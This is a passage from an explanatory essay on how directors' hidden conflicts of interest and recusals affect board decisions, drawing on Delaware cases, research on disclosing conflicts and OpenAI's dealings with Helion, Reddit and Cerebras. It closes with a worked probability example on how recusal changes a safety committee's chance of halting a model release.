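The publisher Macmillan became a takeover target in 1987. Its chairman and chief executive, Edward Evans, and its president, William Reilly, first planned a restructuring that would have given management, which held 4.5% of Macmillan, 39% of one of two new companies. A special committee of directors was supposed to evaluate the plan independently. Evans chose the committee's members. Its financial adviser, Lazard, had spent more than 500 hours on the plan with management before the committee existed, and management did not tell the committee about this work. One outside director later testified that knowing its extent would have given him "serious doubts" about Lazard's independence. A judge blocked the restructuring in July 1988.

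Evans and Reilly then supported a buyout by the investment firm KKR, under which senior managers would own up to 20% of the new company. The rival bidder was the British publisher Robert Maxwell. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (1989) describes what happened when the final bids arrived on the evening of 26 September:

1. Maxwell offered $89 a share in cash. KKR offered $89.50, made up of $82 in cash and the rest in debt securities, and attached conditions designed to end the auction.
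2. Macmillan's financial advisers thought the bids too close to recommend either, and they told Evans and Reilly the amounts.
3. Evans telephoned KKR, revealed that Maxwell had bid "$89, all cash", and said that the bids were close. KKR's representative realised that the call was improper and ended it.
4. The advisers, who apparently knew nothing about the call, asked for higher bids. They also gave KKR hints about how to win that they did not give Maxwell.
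5. The board accepted KKR's improved bid without knowing about the tip. It also granted KKR a lockup, an option to buy some of Macmillan's best businesses, which would make the company less attractive to anyone else.

The tip might never have become public if KKR's own lawyers had not disclosed it. The trial judge found that the auction had been unfair but let the lockup stand, because the misconduct had neither misled Maxwell nor stopped him from bidding more. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It applied the entire fairness test, which it called "intrinsic fairness", because some directors had divided loyalties and the supposedly independent ones had not seriously supervised the sale. The lockup failed, and Maxwell then bought Macmillan for $90.25 a share.

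### A negotiator on both sides

The amounts in the HMG case were much smaller, but the concealment lasted ten years. HMG/Courtland Properties, a real estate investment company, sold part of its interest in a group of retail and industrial sites to investors led by Norman Fieber, one of its own directors. The board knew that Fieber was a buyer, and he abstained from voting. But Lee Gray, HMG's president and also a director, negotiated for the company while secretly arranging to invest on Fieber's side. In *HMG/Courtland Properties, Inc. v. Gray* (1999), Leo Strine of the Delaware Court of Chancery reconstructed how this affected the price.

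The first property was in Wallingford, Connecticut. A 1984 appraisal valued it at $391,000 with its existing lease and $711,800 without it, and HMG's chairman, Maurice Wiener, hoped for a price near the higher figure. Gray reported an offer based on $325,000 and described Fieber as a tough negotiator. Gray's notes from that time divided the property between "HMG 1/3" and "Norm Lee 2/3". When Fieber's side moved up to $350,000, Gray recommended accepting, and Wiener trusted him. Fieber's group paid $233,450 for two-thirds of the property. On the day the sale closed, Gray invested $55,000 through a family partnership called Martine.

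The low price reduced Wiener's expectations for the other 33 properties. HMG sold 35% of them for $2,137,161, again using the valuations that assumed the existing leases. Martine put $300,000 into the buying group for a 13.02% stake. HMG asked to see the group's partnership agreement, which listed Martine, but the copy it received gave Fieber's home address as Martine's. Strine concluded that Gray had helped bring about the address change to hide his interest. Gray then voted with the rest of the board to ratify both sales.

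HMG discovered Gray's interest by accident in 1996. Gray testified that he had decided not to tell the board because he considered it immaterial. Strine applied the entire fairness standard and found that both men had breached their duties of loyalty and care and had defrauded the company. The defendants argued that the prices were fair but failed to persuade him that HMG could not have got materially more if it had known about Gray's interest. He ordered them to compensate the company.

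Fieber's case is more instructive than Gray's for boards that rely on abstention. Fieber disclosed his own interest and abstained, but he knew that Gray was investing with him and did not tell the other directors before they voted. A director who properly declares a conflict and abstains can therefore still breach the duty by failing to disclose someone else's conflict.

### A pay offer in the middle of a merger

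John Haley was chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting firm that agreed in June 2015 to merge with the insurance broker Willis. He negotiated for Towers and was to run the combined company. According to Pillsbury, a law firm that summarised the complaint, Towers' share price fell nearly 9% after the merger was announced, and analysts thought the terms were bad for its stockholders.

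In September Jeffrey Ubben, whose investment fund ValueAct was Willis's second-largest shareholder, sent Haley a proposal for his pay after the merger, worth more than five times what he was earning. Towers' stockholders then seemed likely to reject the merger, so Haley went back to negotiate better terms. He got their special dividend raised from $4.87 a share to $10, but the deal was still worth 7% less than Towers' share price before the merger announcement. The board approved the new terms in November without knowing about the pay proposal. In December 62% of the stockholders voted in favour, and after the merger Haley received a pay package much like the one Ubben had proposed.

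Under the Cinerama test, the stockholders who sued had to allege that Haley had an undisclosed material interest and that a reasonable director would have considered it significant. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because the board already knew that Haley would run a larger company for more money, he had kept the board generally informed about the negotiations, and the proposal was not binding. In June 2020 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed 4–1, according to Davis Polk's *Delaware Supreme Court weighs in on materiality standard for board disclosure*. The court held that general updates were not enough and that an offer could matter before it became binding. A Towers director had also testified that he would have wanted to know about the proposal.

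The dissenting judge agreed with the trial court that the details added nothing material, because the board already expected Haley to get a pay rise (Sherry, 2020, *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged*). That argument would be reasonable if the only missing fact was the size of the rise, but the directors also did not know that the offer came from a large shareholder on the other side, or that Haley already had it when they sent him to bargain with that side again. If they had known, they could have chosen another negotiator or had someone else check his work. British law makes the same distinction by requiring directors to declare the nature of an interest as well as its extent.

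The ruling only allowed the case to continue, with entire fairness as the standard if the stockholders proved their allegations. The case never reached trial. The *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Actions and Proposed Settlements*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, describes settlements totalling $90 million, including $75 million for a parallel federal case about what stockholders had been told. The defendants denied any wrongdoing. Kessler Topaz, one of the stockholders' law firms, reports on its page *Towers Watson & Co.* that the Court of Chancery approved the Delaware settlement in May 2021.

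### Why an honest board was not enough

Directors who took no part in the concealment approved each of these deals. Their good faith did not protect the decisions, because the business judgment rule also presumes that directors were informed, and honest directors can still rely on wrong facts. Trust between colleagues makes concealment easier. Wiener, for example, gave up on a higher price because he had worked with Gray for years and believed him.

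The concealment also makes it impossible to know what the board would have done with the truth, and Delaware law makes the people defending the deal bear that uncertainty. The stockholders in *Haley* had to show only that a reasonable director would have thought the pay proposal significant, not that the board would have rejected the merger. The trial judge in *Macmillan* had effectively asked for proof that the tip changed the result, and the Supreme Court rejected that approach. OpenAI's board kept Zilis after learning about Musk, but by the same reasoning, that would not show that the secret had been insignificant.

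A colleague's deceit removes honest directors' protection under the business judgment rule, which may seem unfair, but the claims usually fall on whoever hid the information. HMG sued Gray, Fieber and the people and entities connected with their investment, and the Delaware suit over Towers named only Haley, Ubben and ValueAct. William Allen, the trial judge in *Cinerama*, complained that Delaware's version of the rule could leave careless directors worse off than other people accused of negligence, but his complaint has less force in cases of concealment. The court in *Macmillan* did criticise the outside directors, though, for letting managers with a stake in one bid run the auction. Pillsbury advises boards to ask negotiators about conflicts instead of relying on them to volunteer the information.

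Suppose a director hides a consulting fee paid by a chip supplier, and a safety committee then clears a release. With no price to examine, a court would have little to review except the committee's process, which missed the fee. But courts developed the Cinerama rule for transactions and might not extend it to a safety decision.

### Missing, unenforced and waived rules

In the best-known corporate examples of this sort of concealment, a rule usually existed already, so better rules might not have prevented it.

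Frank Walsh was an outside director of Tyco, an industrial conglomerate. In 2001 he helped bring about its purchase of CIT, a finance company, by introducing the two chief executives. Tyco paid him $20 million for this, half in cash and half as a donation to a charitable foundation connected to him. Dennis Kozlowski, Tyco's chief executive, arranged the payment without the board's approval. The other directors found out in January 2002 while reviewing a draft of the annual proxy statement, the document a company sends to stockholders before they vote. They asked for the money back, and Walsh refused. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, said that Walsh had signed a filing for the CIT deal knowing it falsely stated that only the investment banks would receive fees. In December 2002 he pleaded guilty to a New York charge, repaid the $20 million and paid a $2.5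 million fine.

No one enforced the rule against hiding such a fee until after Tyco had paid it. Walsh's service was much like Sullivan's at Technicolor, but Sullivan's fellow directors knew about his fee when they voted. Tyco's controls relied on the recipient of a payment and the executive who arranged it to report it. Tyco would probably have discovered the fee if the board had been required to approve any payment to a director and the finance department had refused to pay without that approval.

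The board of the energy company Enron knew that Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, had a conflict of interest, and it waived the rule against it. Enron's code of conduct barred executives from profiting from a business that dealt with the company unless the chairman approved. Fastow wanted to run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would buy assets from Enron and trade with it. He would know the lowest price Enron would accept, and the partnerships would gain if Enron accepted less. The board allowed this in June and October 1999. Its conditions included that the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer review each deal and that board committees conduct a yearly review.

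A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, reported in February 2002 that these controls had not worked. Reviews were brief, and Jeffrey Skilling, the company's president, had not signed many of the forms that had a space for his approval. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) that directors first learned in October 2001 that Fastow had made about $45 million from the partnerships. A year earlier, one board committee had asked another to look into his earnings, but nobody did.

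Powers's committee also found that Fastow had hidden a separate investment, in which a family foundation put in $25,000 and received about $4.5 million within a few months. The board's willingness to waive the code for the large conflict may have made it less alert to the concealed one. Enron's directors knew the nature of Fastow's interest but let two years pass without learning its extent. The British formula covers both, and the extent matters most after a waiver. The same problem arises whenever a board accepts a conflict and then stops asking about it. OpenAI's board has had to decide whether to do that with Sam Altman's investments.

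In September 2024, the SEC said that James Craigie, a former chief executive and later a director of Church & Dwight, which makes Arm & Hammer baking soda, had left his close friendship with a senior executive of the company out of his director questionnaire. US companies commonly ask directors to complete a yearly questionnaire about their ties, and they use the answers when they tell investors which directors are independent. Church & Dwight's proxy statements described Craigie as independent. According to the SEC, he had spent more than $100,000 on taking the executive and the executive's spouse on holidays, shared confidential information with the executive about the search for a new chief executive, and asked the executive not to tell the current chief executive about the friendship. Craigie settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $175,000 and accepted a five-year ban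 from serving as a director or officer of a public company.

Here too the company had a rule but no practical way to enforce it, because it relied on Craigie's own answers. The SEC enforced the rule afterwards. Its case should encourage directors to report friendships, but only at companies whose questionnaires ask about them. An unlisted AI laboratory has no proxy statement for the SEC to correct, so it may have no similar rule unless its board writes one.

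Codes of personal conduct may also require directors to disclose information, although they mostly govern behaviour. Suppose an AI company's code requires directors to report close relationships that could create a security risk, and one director's partner has links to a foreign intelligence service. If the director knew of the links and hid them, the company had a rule but did not enforce it in time. If the director reported them and the board took no precautions, the board in effect waived the rule.

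The code would not help if the director did not know about the links, because people can report only what they know. To cover that case, the company would have to ask about the relationship itself and let someone else assess it. Many directors would find that intrusive, and it would be hard to justify for people whose decisions carry no comparable risk.

### Whether disclosure makes advice worse

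The argument so far depends on the assumption that a board is better off knowing about a conflict. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested a similar assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and their results were discouraging.

Their volunteers guessed the value of coins in a set of jars. Some, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for accurate guesses. Others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely, and each sent an estimator a suggested value. The researchers varied how they paid the advisers and what the estimators knew about it:

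| | Advisers paid for the estimator's accuracy | Advisers paid for high guesses, estimators not told | Advisers paid for high guesses, estimators told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | about $16.50 | about $20 | about $24 |
| Average guess | about $14 | about $17 | about $18 |

Paying advisers for high guesses raised their suggestions by nearly $4. Telling the estimators about the payment raised the suggestions by another $4. The estimators then trusted the advice less, but they adjusted for less than $3 of the extra $4, so their guesses still went up, and disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off.

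The same researchers investigated the causes in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Others seem to feel that giving a warning gives them a moral licence to push harder. The researchers also found that showing people the biased advice side by side with unbiased advice was a partial remedy.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, describes another problem with disclosing conflicts of interest. People who learned about an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. They felt less pressure when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when they could decide in private or change their minds later.

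Other results are more favourable to disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. This benefit is easy to overlook because registers don't record the conflicts that directors decline. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure could also reduce bias where professional norms required advisers to put the client first, apparently by reminding them of the norm.

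The coin advisers were strangers who owed the estimators nothing and would never deal with them again, whereas directors owe fiduciary duties, risk lawsuits and have reputations to protect. Sah's 2019 result may therefore describe directors better than the coin experiment does. A board can also ask for a second opinion or exclude the conflicted director, which the estimators could not do. But directors work together for years, and suggesting that a colleague is biased is more awkward than ignoring a stranger's guess about coins. A director who has just announced a stake in a chip supplier may feel free to argue strongly for a release, and colleagues may go along with it so as not to seem to accuse the director of bias.

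The experiments therefore give little support to keeping conflicts secret. Gray's fellow directors needed to know that he was a buyer so that they could choose another negotiator, an option that no estimator had. The results bear more directly on boards that hear about a conflict and carry on as before. The 2013 findings suggest having the chair or outside counsel report the conflict to such a board before the meeting, and letting the other directors discuss the matter without the person concerned. Researchers have yet to run the coin experiment with a group that can exclude its adviser, which would be a much closer model of a board.

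## Recusal, and OpenAI's deals with companies its directors invest in

Companies tend to report a conflicted director's withdrawal from a decision in one sentence, saying that the director "recused himself". But directors withdraw to very different extents and keep different amounts of influence. OpenAI's record is useful here because Sam Altman, its chief executive and a director, described under oath what his own recusals covered.

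### How far a director withdraws

| The director gives up | The director can still |
|---|---|
| The vote | Propose the deal, argue for it and watch how colleagues react |
| The vote and the discussion | Read the papers and suggest changes to the people who write them |
| The vote, the discussion and the papers | Ask staff how the matter is going and let them know what outcome would be welcome |
| All of these, and contact with staff about the matter | Influence only people who already know or guess the director's wishes |

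An outside director who visits the office a few times a year can usually recuse effectively by giving up the vote, the discussion and the board papers. A chief executive who sits on the board talks to staff every day and sets their pay, so giving up the vote changes little unless the contact with staff stops too.

Boards often let a recused director answer questions before leaving, so the board can still use what the director knows. This works if the questions are about facts, such as how a supplier's chips perform, but less well if the director uses the answers to argue for a particular decision.

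Under Britain's model articles, the standard constitution for private companies, a director with an interest in a proposed deal with the company doesn't count towards the vote or the quorum, the minimum number of directors who must take part. If directors disagree about whether a colleague may take part, the chair decides, or the other directors do if the dispute concerns the chair. The articles don't cover board papers or staff.

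Delaware has no equivalent rule for boards in general. Directors usually decide for themselves whether to recuse. The others can refer the matter to a committee that excludes a conflicted colleague, and a judge may review the arrangement years later.

When judges do examine a director's abstention, they treat it as a partial defence at best. In *In re Tri-Star Pictures* (1995), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that a director who plays no part in deciding on a deal normally can't be liable for approving it. But it refused to make abstention an automatic defence, since a director can shape a deal without voting on it. *Weinberger* had already set a demanding standard for people who serve on two boards, referring to "total abstention from any participation in the matter". Norman Fieber abstained on the HMG property sales but was still liable because he did not disclose his fellow buyer's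 involvement.

### A venture fund in the chief executive's name

Recusal is impossible when the other directors don't know there is a conflict. OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, and Microsoft and other outside investors supplied about $175 million. Altman legally owned the fund, though it looked like OpenAI's own investment arm. Reporters found this out in early 2024, and that spring control passed to Ian Hathaway, who had been helping to manage the fund. OpenAI said that using Altman's name had been the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

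Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

Both accounts could be accurate, since Altman may have earned nothing from the fund and still not told the board that he owned it. Whoever controls a venture fund normally owes fiduciary duties to its investors, so even without a share in the profits, Altman probably owed duties to both those investors and OpenAI. The fund also offered its companies early access to OpenAI's technology, and Altman personally invested in many startups. Directors who knew that he controlled the fund could have asked whether it was backing companies he held shares in.

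The board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 reportedly had wider worries of this kind. In a letter to Altman, the US House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that those directors knew little about his personal investments and could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. According to the same report, the board formed after his return set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts among directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but it did not publish details of the committee's work, so outsiders can't tell which deals the committee reviewed or how much recusal it required.

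### Helion

The most closely documented recusal concerns Helion Energy, a company in Everett, Washington, that hopes to build the first commercial nuclear fusion power plant. Altman first invested in 2015, became its chairman, and put in another $375 million in 2021. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that he owned about a third of the company, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire.

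Altman testified in May 2026 that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the idea (Reuters, *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, who was still a director then, told the jury about a proposal for a large energy supply agreement, apparently the same proposal. Altman and Greg Brockman, who had both disclosed their interests in Helion, did not vote.

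Even so, Zilis thought the deal was unlike anything else the board had considered. Local News Matters quotes her as calling it "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", because Helion had not shown that it could produce energy at scale. She said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach.

Her unease is weak evidence that the deal was bad, but better evidence that the recusal was inadequate. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, so a right to buy fusion power could be a cheap bet even though that power may never exist. But the directors heard the case for an unproven technology from the person with the most to gain, and withholding his vote afterwards did not undo that.

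The first agreement followed in 2024 and gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power later, but OpenAI has never received any. Altman testified that he was recused on both sides and did not sign it. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, then asked what recusal had meant in practice, and Altman said that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That is more than abstaining from a vote, but it still allows a director to propose a deal, speak up for the other company and discuss the deal with staff.

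Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were discussing a much larger deal. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reports that the talks concerned 5 gigawatts of fusion power by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Altman wrote on X that he would still be recused from negotiations because he kept a financial interest, a promise that goes further than the definition of recusal he gave in court two months later. His resignation ended his duties as a Helion director, so he was no longer a dual fiduciary, but he still held his stake, which was probably the stronger reason to favour Helion.

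According to a later *Journal* report, which the House letter cites, Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. On paper, a one-third stake in Helion would have risen from under $2 billion to more than $11 billion, before allowing for the new shares.

OpenAI declined to invest, which is the best evidence that its safeguards worked, since a company that did whatever its chief executive wanted would have agreed. But it agreed to a contract giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. Business Today (2026) reports that Helion has cited this contract in talks with prospective investors and now hopes to raise $250 million at a $15 billion valuation. At that price Altman's third would be worth about $5 billion, again before dilution.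 So although OpenAI turned down the deal that would have helped him most, the contract it accepted may still have raised the value of his shares considerably, and recusal can't prevent that kind of gain.

### Reddit, Cerebras and the rest

Helion was the largest of nine Altman holdings on a list Molo showed the jury, all in companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters puts their combined value at more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing. Altman had already sold his shares in Reddit, a stake whose value passed $600 million when trading in the company's stock began in 2024.

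Altman held the Reddit shares while helping negotiate a $200 million agreement for OpenAI to use Reddit's data. Molo called this an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He added that other people were in the room and that the board would approve the final terms. He called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal".

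Few people would call a director who negotiates the deal recused. The safeguards he described were real, and much better than HMG's in its dealings with Lee Gray, because OpenAI's board knew about the conflict and could have sent someone else to negotiate. But directors who see only the final terms can't judge the offers their negotiator never made, and HMG lost money this way.

The case that bears most directly on safety decisions is Cerebras, a chip maker. In January 2026 it announced a deal under which OpenAI would use 750 megawatts of its computing equipment. The press reported a price of about $10 billion, but Cerebras said in the prospectus for its May share sale that the deal was worth more than $20 billion. Altman owned $3.2 million of Cerebras at the end of 2025. That was less than 0.1% of his fortune, which *Forbes* estimates at $4 billion, and even a tenfold rise would leave the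 stake under 1%. It would be hard to call the stake material under Delaware's actual-person standard.

Brockman also owns stakes in Cerebras and Helion, The American Bazaar reports. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page from autumn 2026, lists another Cerebras shareholder, Adam D'Angelo, a director who also runs the question-and-answer site Quora. D'Angelo was on the SSC, which can halt releases, when OpenAI put the committee under independent leadership in 2024. Earlier examples in this subject often involve an imaginary chip supplier whose sales depend on a release, but D'Angelo reportedly had shares in a real chip supplier. Whether that mattered depends on how large the stake was compared with his other wealth. No public evidence links it to any safety decision.

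OpenAI also has its own interest in Cerebras, which makes the directors' shares harder to treat as a separate problem. It lent Cerebras $1 billion and received rights to a stake that it gains in stages. Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026) reports that about a sixth was already available, that a similar portion would follow if Cerebras kept an average valuation of $40 billion for a month, and that the rest depends on OpenAI buying the full 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in their agreement. A director with Cerebras shares could honestly say that a higher Cerebras price is good for OpenAI. A long halt to an important model might reduce the computing capacity OpenAI needs, which gives the company a commercial reason to avoid one, and its charter is supposed to keep such reasons out of safety decisions.

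Brockman's position makes it harder to decide who should take over when Altman withdraws. As president, Brockman would be an obvious choice, but he has stakes in Helion and Cerebras and a share of Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*. His nearly $30 billion stake in OpenAI would count in his favour in a negotiation with Helion, because he would lose far more than he gained if OpenAI overpaid. In a decision about halting a model, though, it would be the most serious interest of all. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman has only an indirect stake in OpenAI, through the startup investor Y Combinator.

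### The chair's defence and the inquiries

Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board when Altman returned, defended him at the trial. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* reports that Taylor called him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* adds that Taylor emphasised that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions.

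Taylor has seen what Altman disclosed, which his critics have not, and the refusal to invest in Helion supports him. But he joined the board after the events Toner described, so he can't answer her complaint about the Startup Fund from experience. Full disclosure also doesn't stop a director from putting the deal on the agenda. Taylor's own company, Sierra, is an OpenAI business partner, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. This public tie doesn't make his testimony false, but it may make it awkward for him, as chair, to insist on strict rules for everyone else.

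James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, the same week as the testimony. He said the committee was investigating whether money given to charities was raising the value of companies in which the charities' executives or directors had stakes. He asked for a briefing about the audit committee by 22 May, with all documents since 2015 on the audit committee and on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies.

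Four days later ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's, wrote to the SEC, which reviews the documents companies must file before selling shares to the public. Their letter accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings especially closely and make sure investors could see its conflicts of interest and its executives' transactions. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) explains that they thought state pension funds would be "forced buyers", because the funds own baskets of shares that would include OpenAI once it was listed.

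The attorneys general also objected that Altman's lack of direct OpenAI shares left his finances with "only limited alignment" with the company's performance. This concern makes sense for an investor, because someone who owns a third of the supplier and almost none of the buyer has a reason to let the buyer overpay. But the obvious remedy, a large grant of OpenAI shares, would give him a new reason to oppose halting a model. Selling his outside stakes would serve OpenAI's mission better, though he may not want to, and Helion's shares would be hard to sell quickly.

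Neither inquiry has produced a public result. The SEC declined to comment on the letter. In its autumn review of the year, *OpenAI Report Card* listed the House investigation and the attorneys general's request but reported no outcome for either. The trial settled nothing about Altman's recusals, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late.

OpenAI's plan to go public may matter more than the politicians do. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that the company filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on 8 June. Because the filing was confidential, outsiders cannot see whether the SEC has raised the conflicts. US rules require a listed company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, so OpenAI would have to disclose the Helion and Cerebras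 contracts if they meet that test. In an opinion article for Fortune (2026), members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than fifty nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, said that they too had asked the SEC to insist on full disclosure of OpenAI's governance risks. They may have to wait, because OpenAI was considering a listing as late as 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*.

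### Staff who know what the chief executive wants

According to the *Journal* report quoted in the House letter, Altman's proposal to invest in Helion "unnerved" some of OpenAI's staff. A few avoided the Slack channel the company had created to discuss it because they feared their messages would end up in court.

Even if Altman had withdrawn from every meeting, staff would still have known that he had proposed the deal, that he owned a large part of Helion, and that they would go on working for him afterwards. An analyst who reported a weakness in Helion's engineering plan would risk annoying the chief executive and perhaps being questioned by a lawyer, while leaving it out would carry little risk because someone else might notice it. If enough analysts reasoned this way, the directors who had not recused themselves would receive an incomplete file without knowing it.

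Recusal can still limit a chief executive's later influence. A chief executive who stops talking to staff about the deal can't press them for progress, find out who objected, or improve the proposal after hearing the objections. It also helps if the analysts report on this matter to someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive. Outside advisers have less to fear, although it matters who picks them, since the Macmillan committee's adviser had first worked for management. Staff will still know what they knew before the recusal. A conflicted executive who wants the board to get honest advice would do best not to propose the deal, and to let someone with no stake find it.

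Recusal is harder for safety decisions. OpenAI can do without Altman's opinion on a deal with Helion, but he can't be recused from decisions about releasing models without giving up much of his job as chief executive. Under OpenAI's framework, he or someone he designates makes the first decision, and everyone who writes a Safeguards Report knows roughly when he wants the model released. So the protection has to come from directors who can hear from staff without him.

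### Two directors who acted in the open

A better example from OpenAI's history dates from 2017, when the foundation Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. On its public page about the grant, the foundation disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, and that both men advised the foundation. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in 2026.

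These ties were very close, and a stock exchange would have wanted to know about all of them. But they were disclosed, so any director, employee or journalist could take them into account, which was not true of Zilis's tie to Musk. The disclosure also shows how quickly such statements go out of date. Daniela Amodei later went to work at OpenAI, and in 2021 she and her brother founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year. A disclosure that was complete in 2017 would have missed the fact that mattered most by 2021, that a director's wife was helping to run a competitor.

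Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, announced in March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board to avoid conflicts with the companies he and his venture capital firm invested in. He was a partner at that firm, Greylock, sat on Microsoft's board and had co-founded Inflection AI, which was building its own chatbot. Recusal would have been a poor alternative, because a director who invests widely in AI would have had to miss a large part of every meeting.

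Semafor, a news site, reported in November 2023 that Hoffman had been privately unhappy about leaving the board, contrary to the impression the announcement gave. If so, his case illustrates that conflict rules affect who holds power on a board as well as how well it decides. A chief executive can sincerely raise a director's conflict and also welcome that director's departure.

Unlike recusal, resignation lets the board fill the seat with someone free to take part in every decision. OpenAI's board got little benefit from this in 2023, because Hoffman, Zilis and a third director left within months of one another and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements.

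### What an empty seat does to the vote

The effect of leaving a seat empty is easy to calculate. Imagine a committee of five deciding whether to halt a release. Each member, after reading the evidence, has a probability of 0.6 of voting to halt, independently of the others, and three votes are needed. The chance of a halt is the chance of getting three, four or five votes:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

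Now suppose that one member has promised an investor never to vote for a halt. Three of the other four must vote for it:

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.475

If the committee discovers the promise and recuses that member, the result depends on how it counts the remaining votes.

| Committee | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|
| Five free members, three votes needed | 0.683 |
| One member bound to vote against a halt, three votes needed | 0.475 |
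| That member recused, three of the other four needed | 0.475 |
| That member recused, two of the other four enough | 0.821 |
| That member recused, an independent substitute votes instead | 0.683 |

If a motion still needs three votes, a director's recusal has the same effect as a vote against it. The investor gets what the director's promise would have delivered, although the minutes show that the director acted properly. This is the usual situation under Delaware law, where a motion ordinarily needs a majority of the members present, and a majority of four is three.

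The reason is the default, meaning what happens if the committee can't agree. Here the release goes ahead, as an approved release does at OpenAI, so an absent member has the same effect as a vote for release. If the company instead needed three votes to release the model, the same recusal would raise the chance of a halt to 0.821, because a two–two tie would stop the release. Only the substitute restores the unconflicted committee's 0.683 chance of a halt.

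Suppose instead that the bound member has promised a campaign group to vote for every halt. The member's vote raises the chance of a halt to 0.821, because only two of the others then need to vote for it. Recusal under the three-vote rule lowers the chance to 0.475, replacing a bias toward halting with a bias against it. People who worry most about AI risk often have friends, spouses or former colleagues at rival laboratories, as Karnofsky did, so a strict recusal rule with release as the default could reduce the influence of a committee's safety-minded members more than that of its other members.

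The calculation rests on assumptions that no real committee meets. The figure of 0.6 is invented, and the calculation does not show that halting would be right. Members read the same reports and listen to one another, so their votes are not independent. If the four unbound members always voted together, every row of the table would give 0.6, because the fifth vote would never matter. The default therefore has the most effect when the evidence divides the committee, which is also when directors are most likely to argue about who should have recused themselves.

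The calculation also assumes that a recused member has no influence on the others. Suppose instead that the member is a chief executive whose known wishes lead staff to soften their reports, and that each remaining member's probability of voting to halt falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If a halt needs three of the four remaining votes, its probability drops from 0.475 to 0.313. Adding a substitute who reads the same softened reports raises it only to 0.5, slightly higher than when a bound member sat on the committee and voted.

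## The duty to oversee safety and the bodies built to perform it

Directors who vote on softened reports have usually done nothing unlawful, because courts judge them on the information they could reasonably get. But Delaware law requires a board to make some effort to get information, which judges call the duty of oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a special body to strengthen oversight of safety, and both bodies depend on people who may have private obligations.

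### What the law demands

Caremark International, a health care company, paid doctors who referred patients to it, and prosecutors treated some of the payments as illegal inducements. The company pleaded guilty and paid about $250 million. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 Judge William Allen approved a proposed settlement as fair because he thought the claims were weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would breach this duty, and he thought such a claim might be the hardest in corporate law to win.

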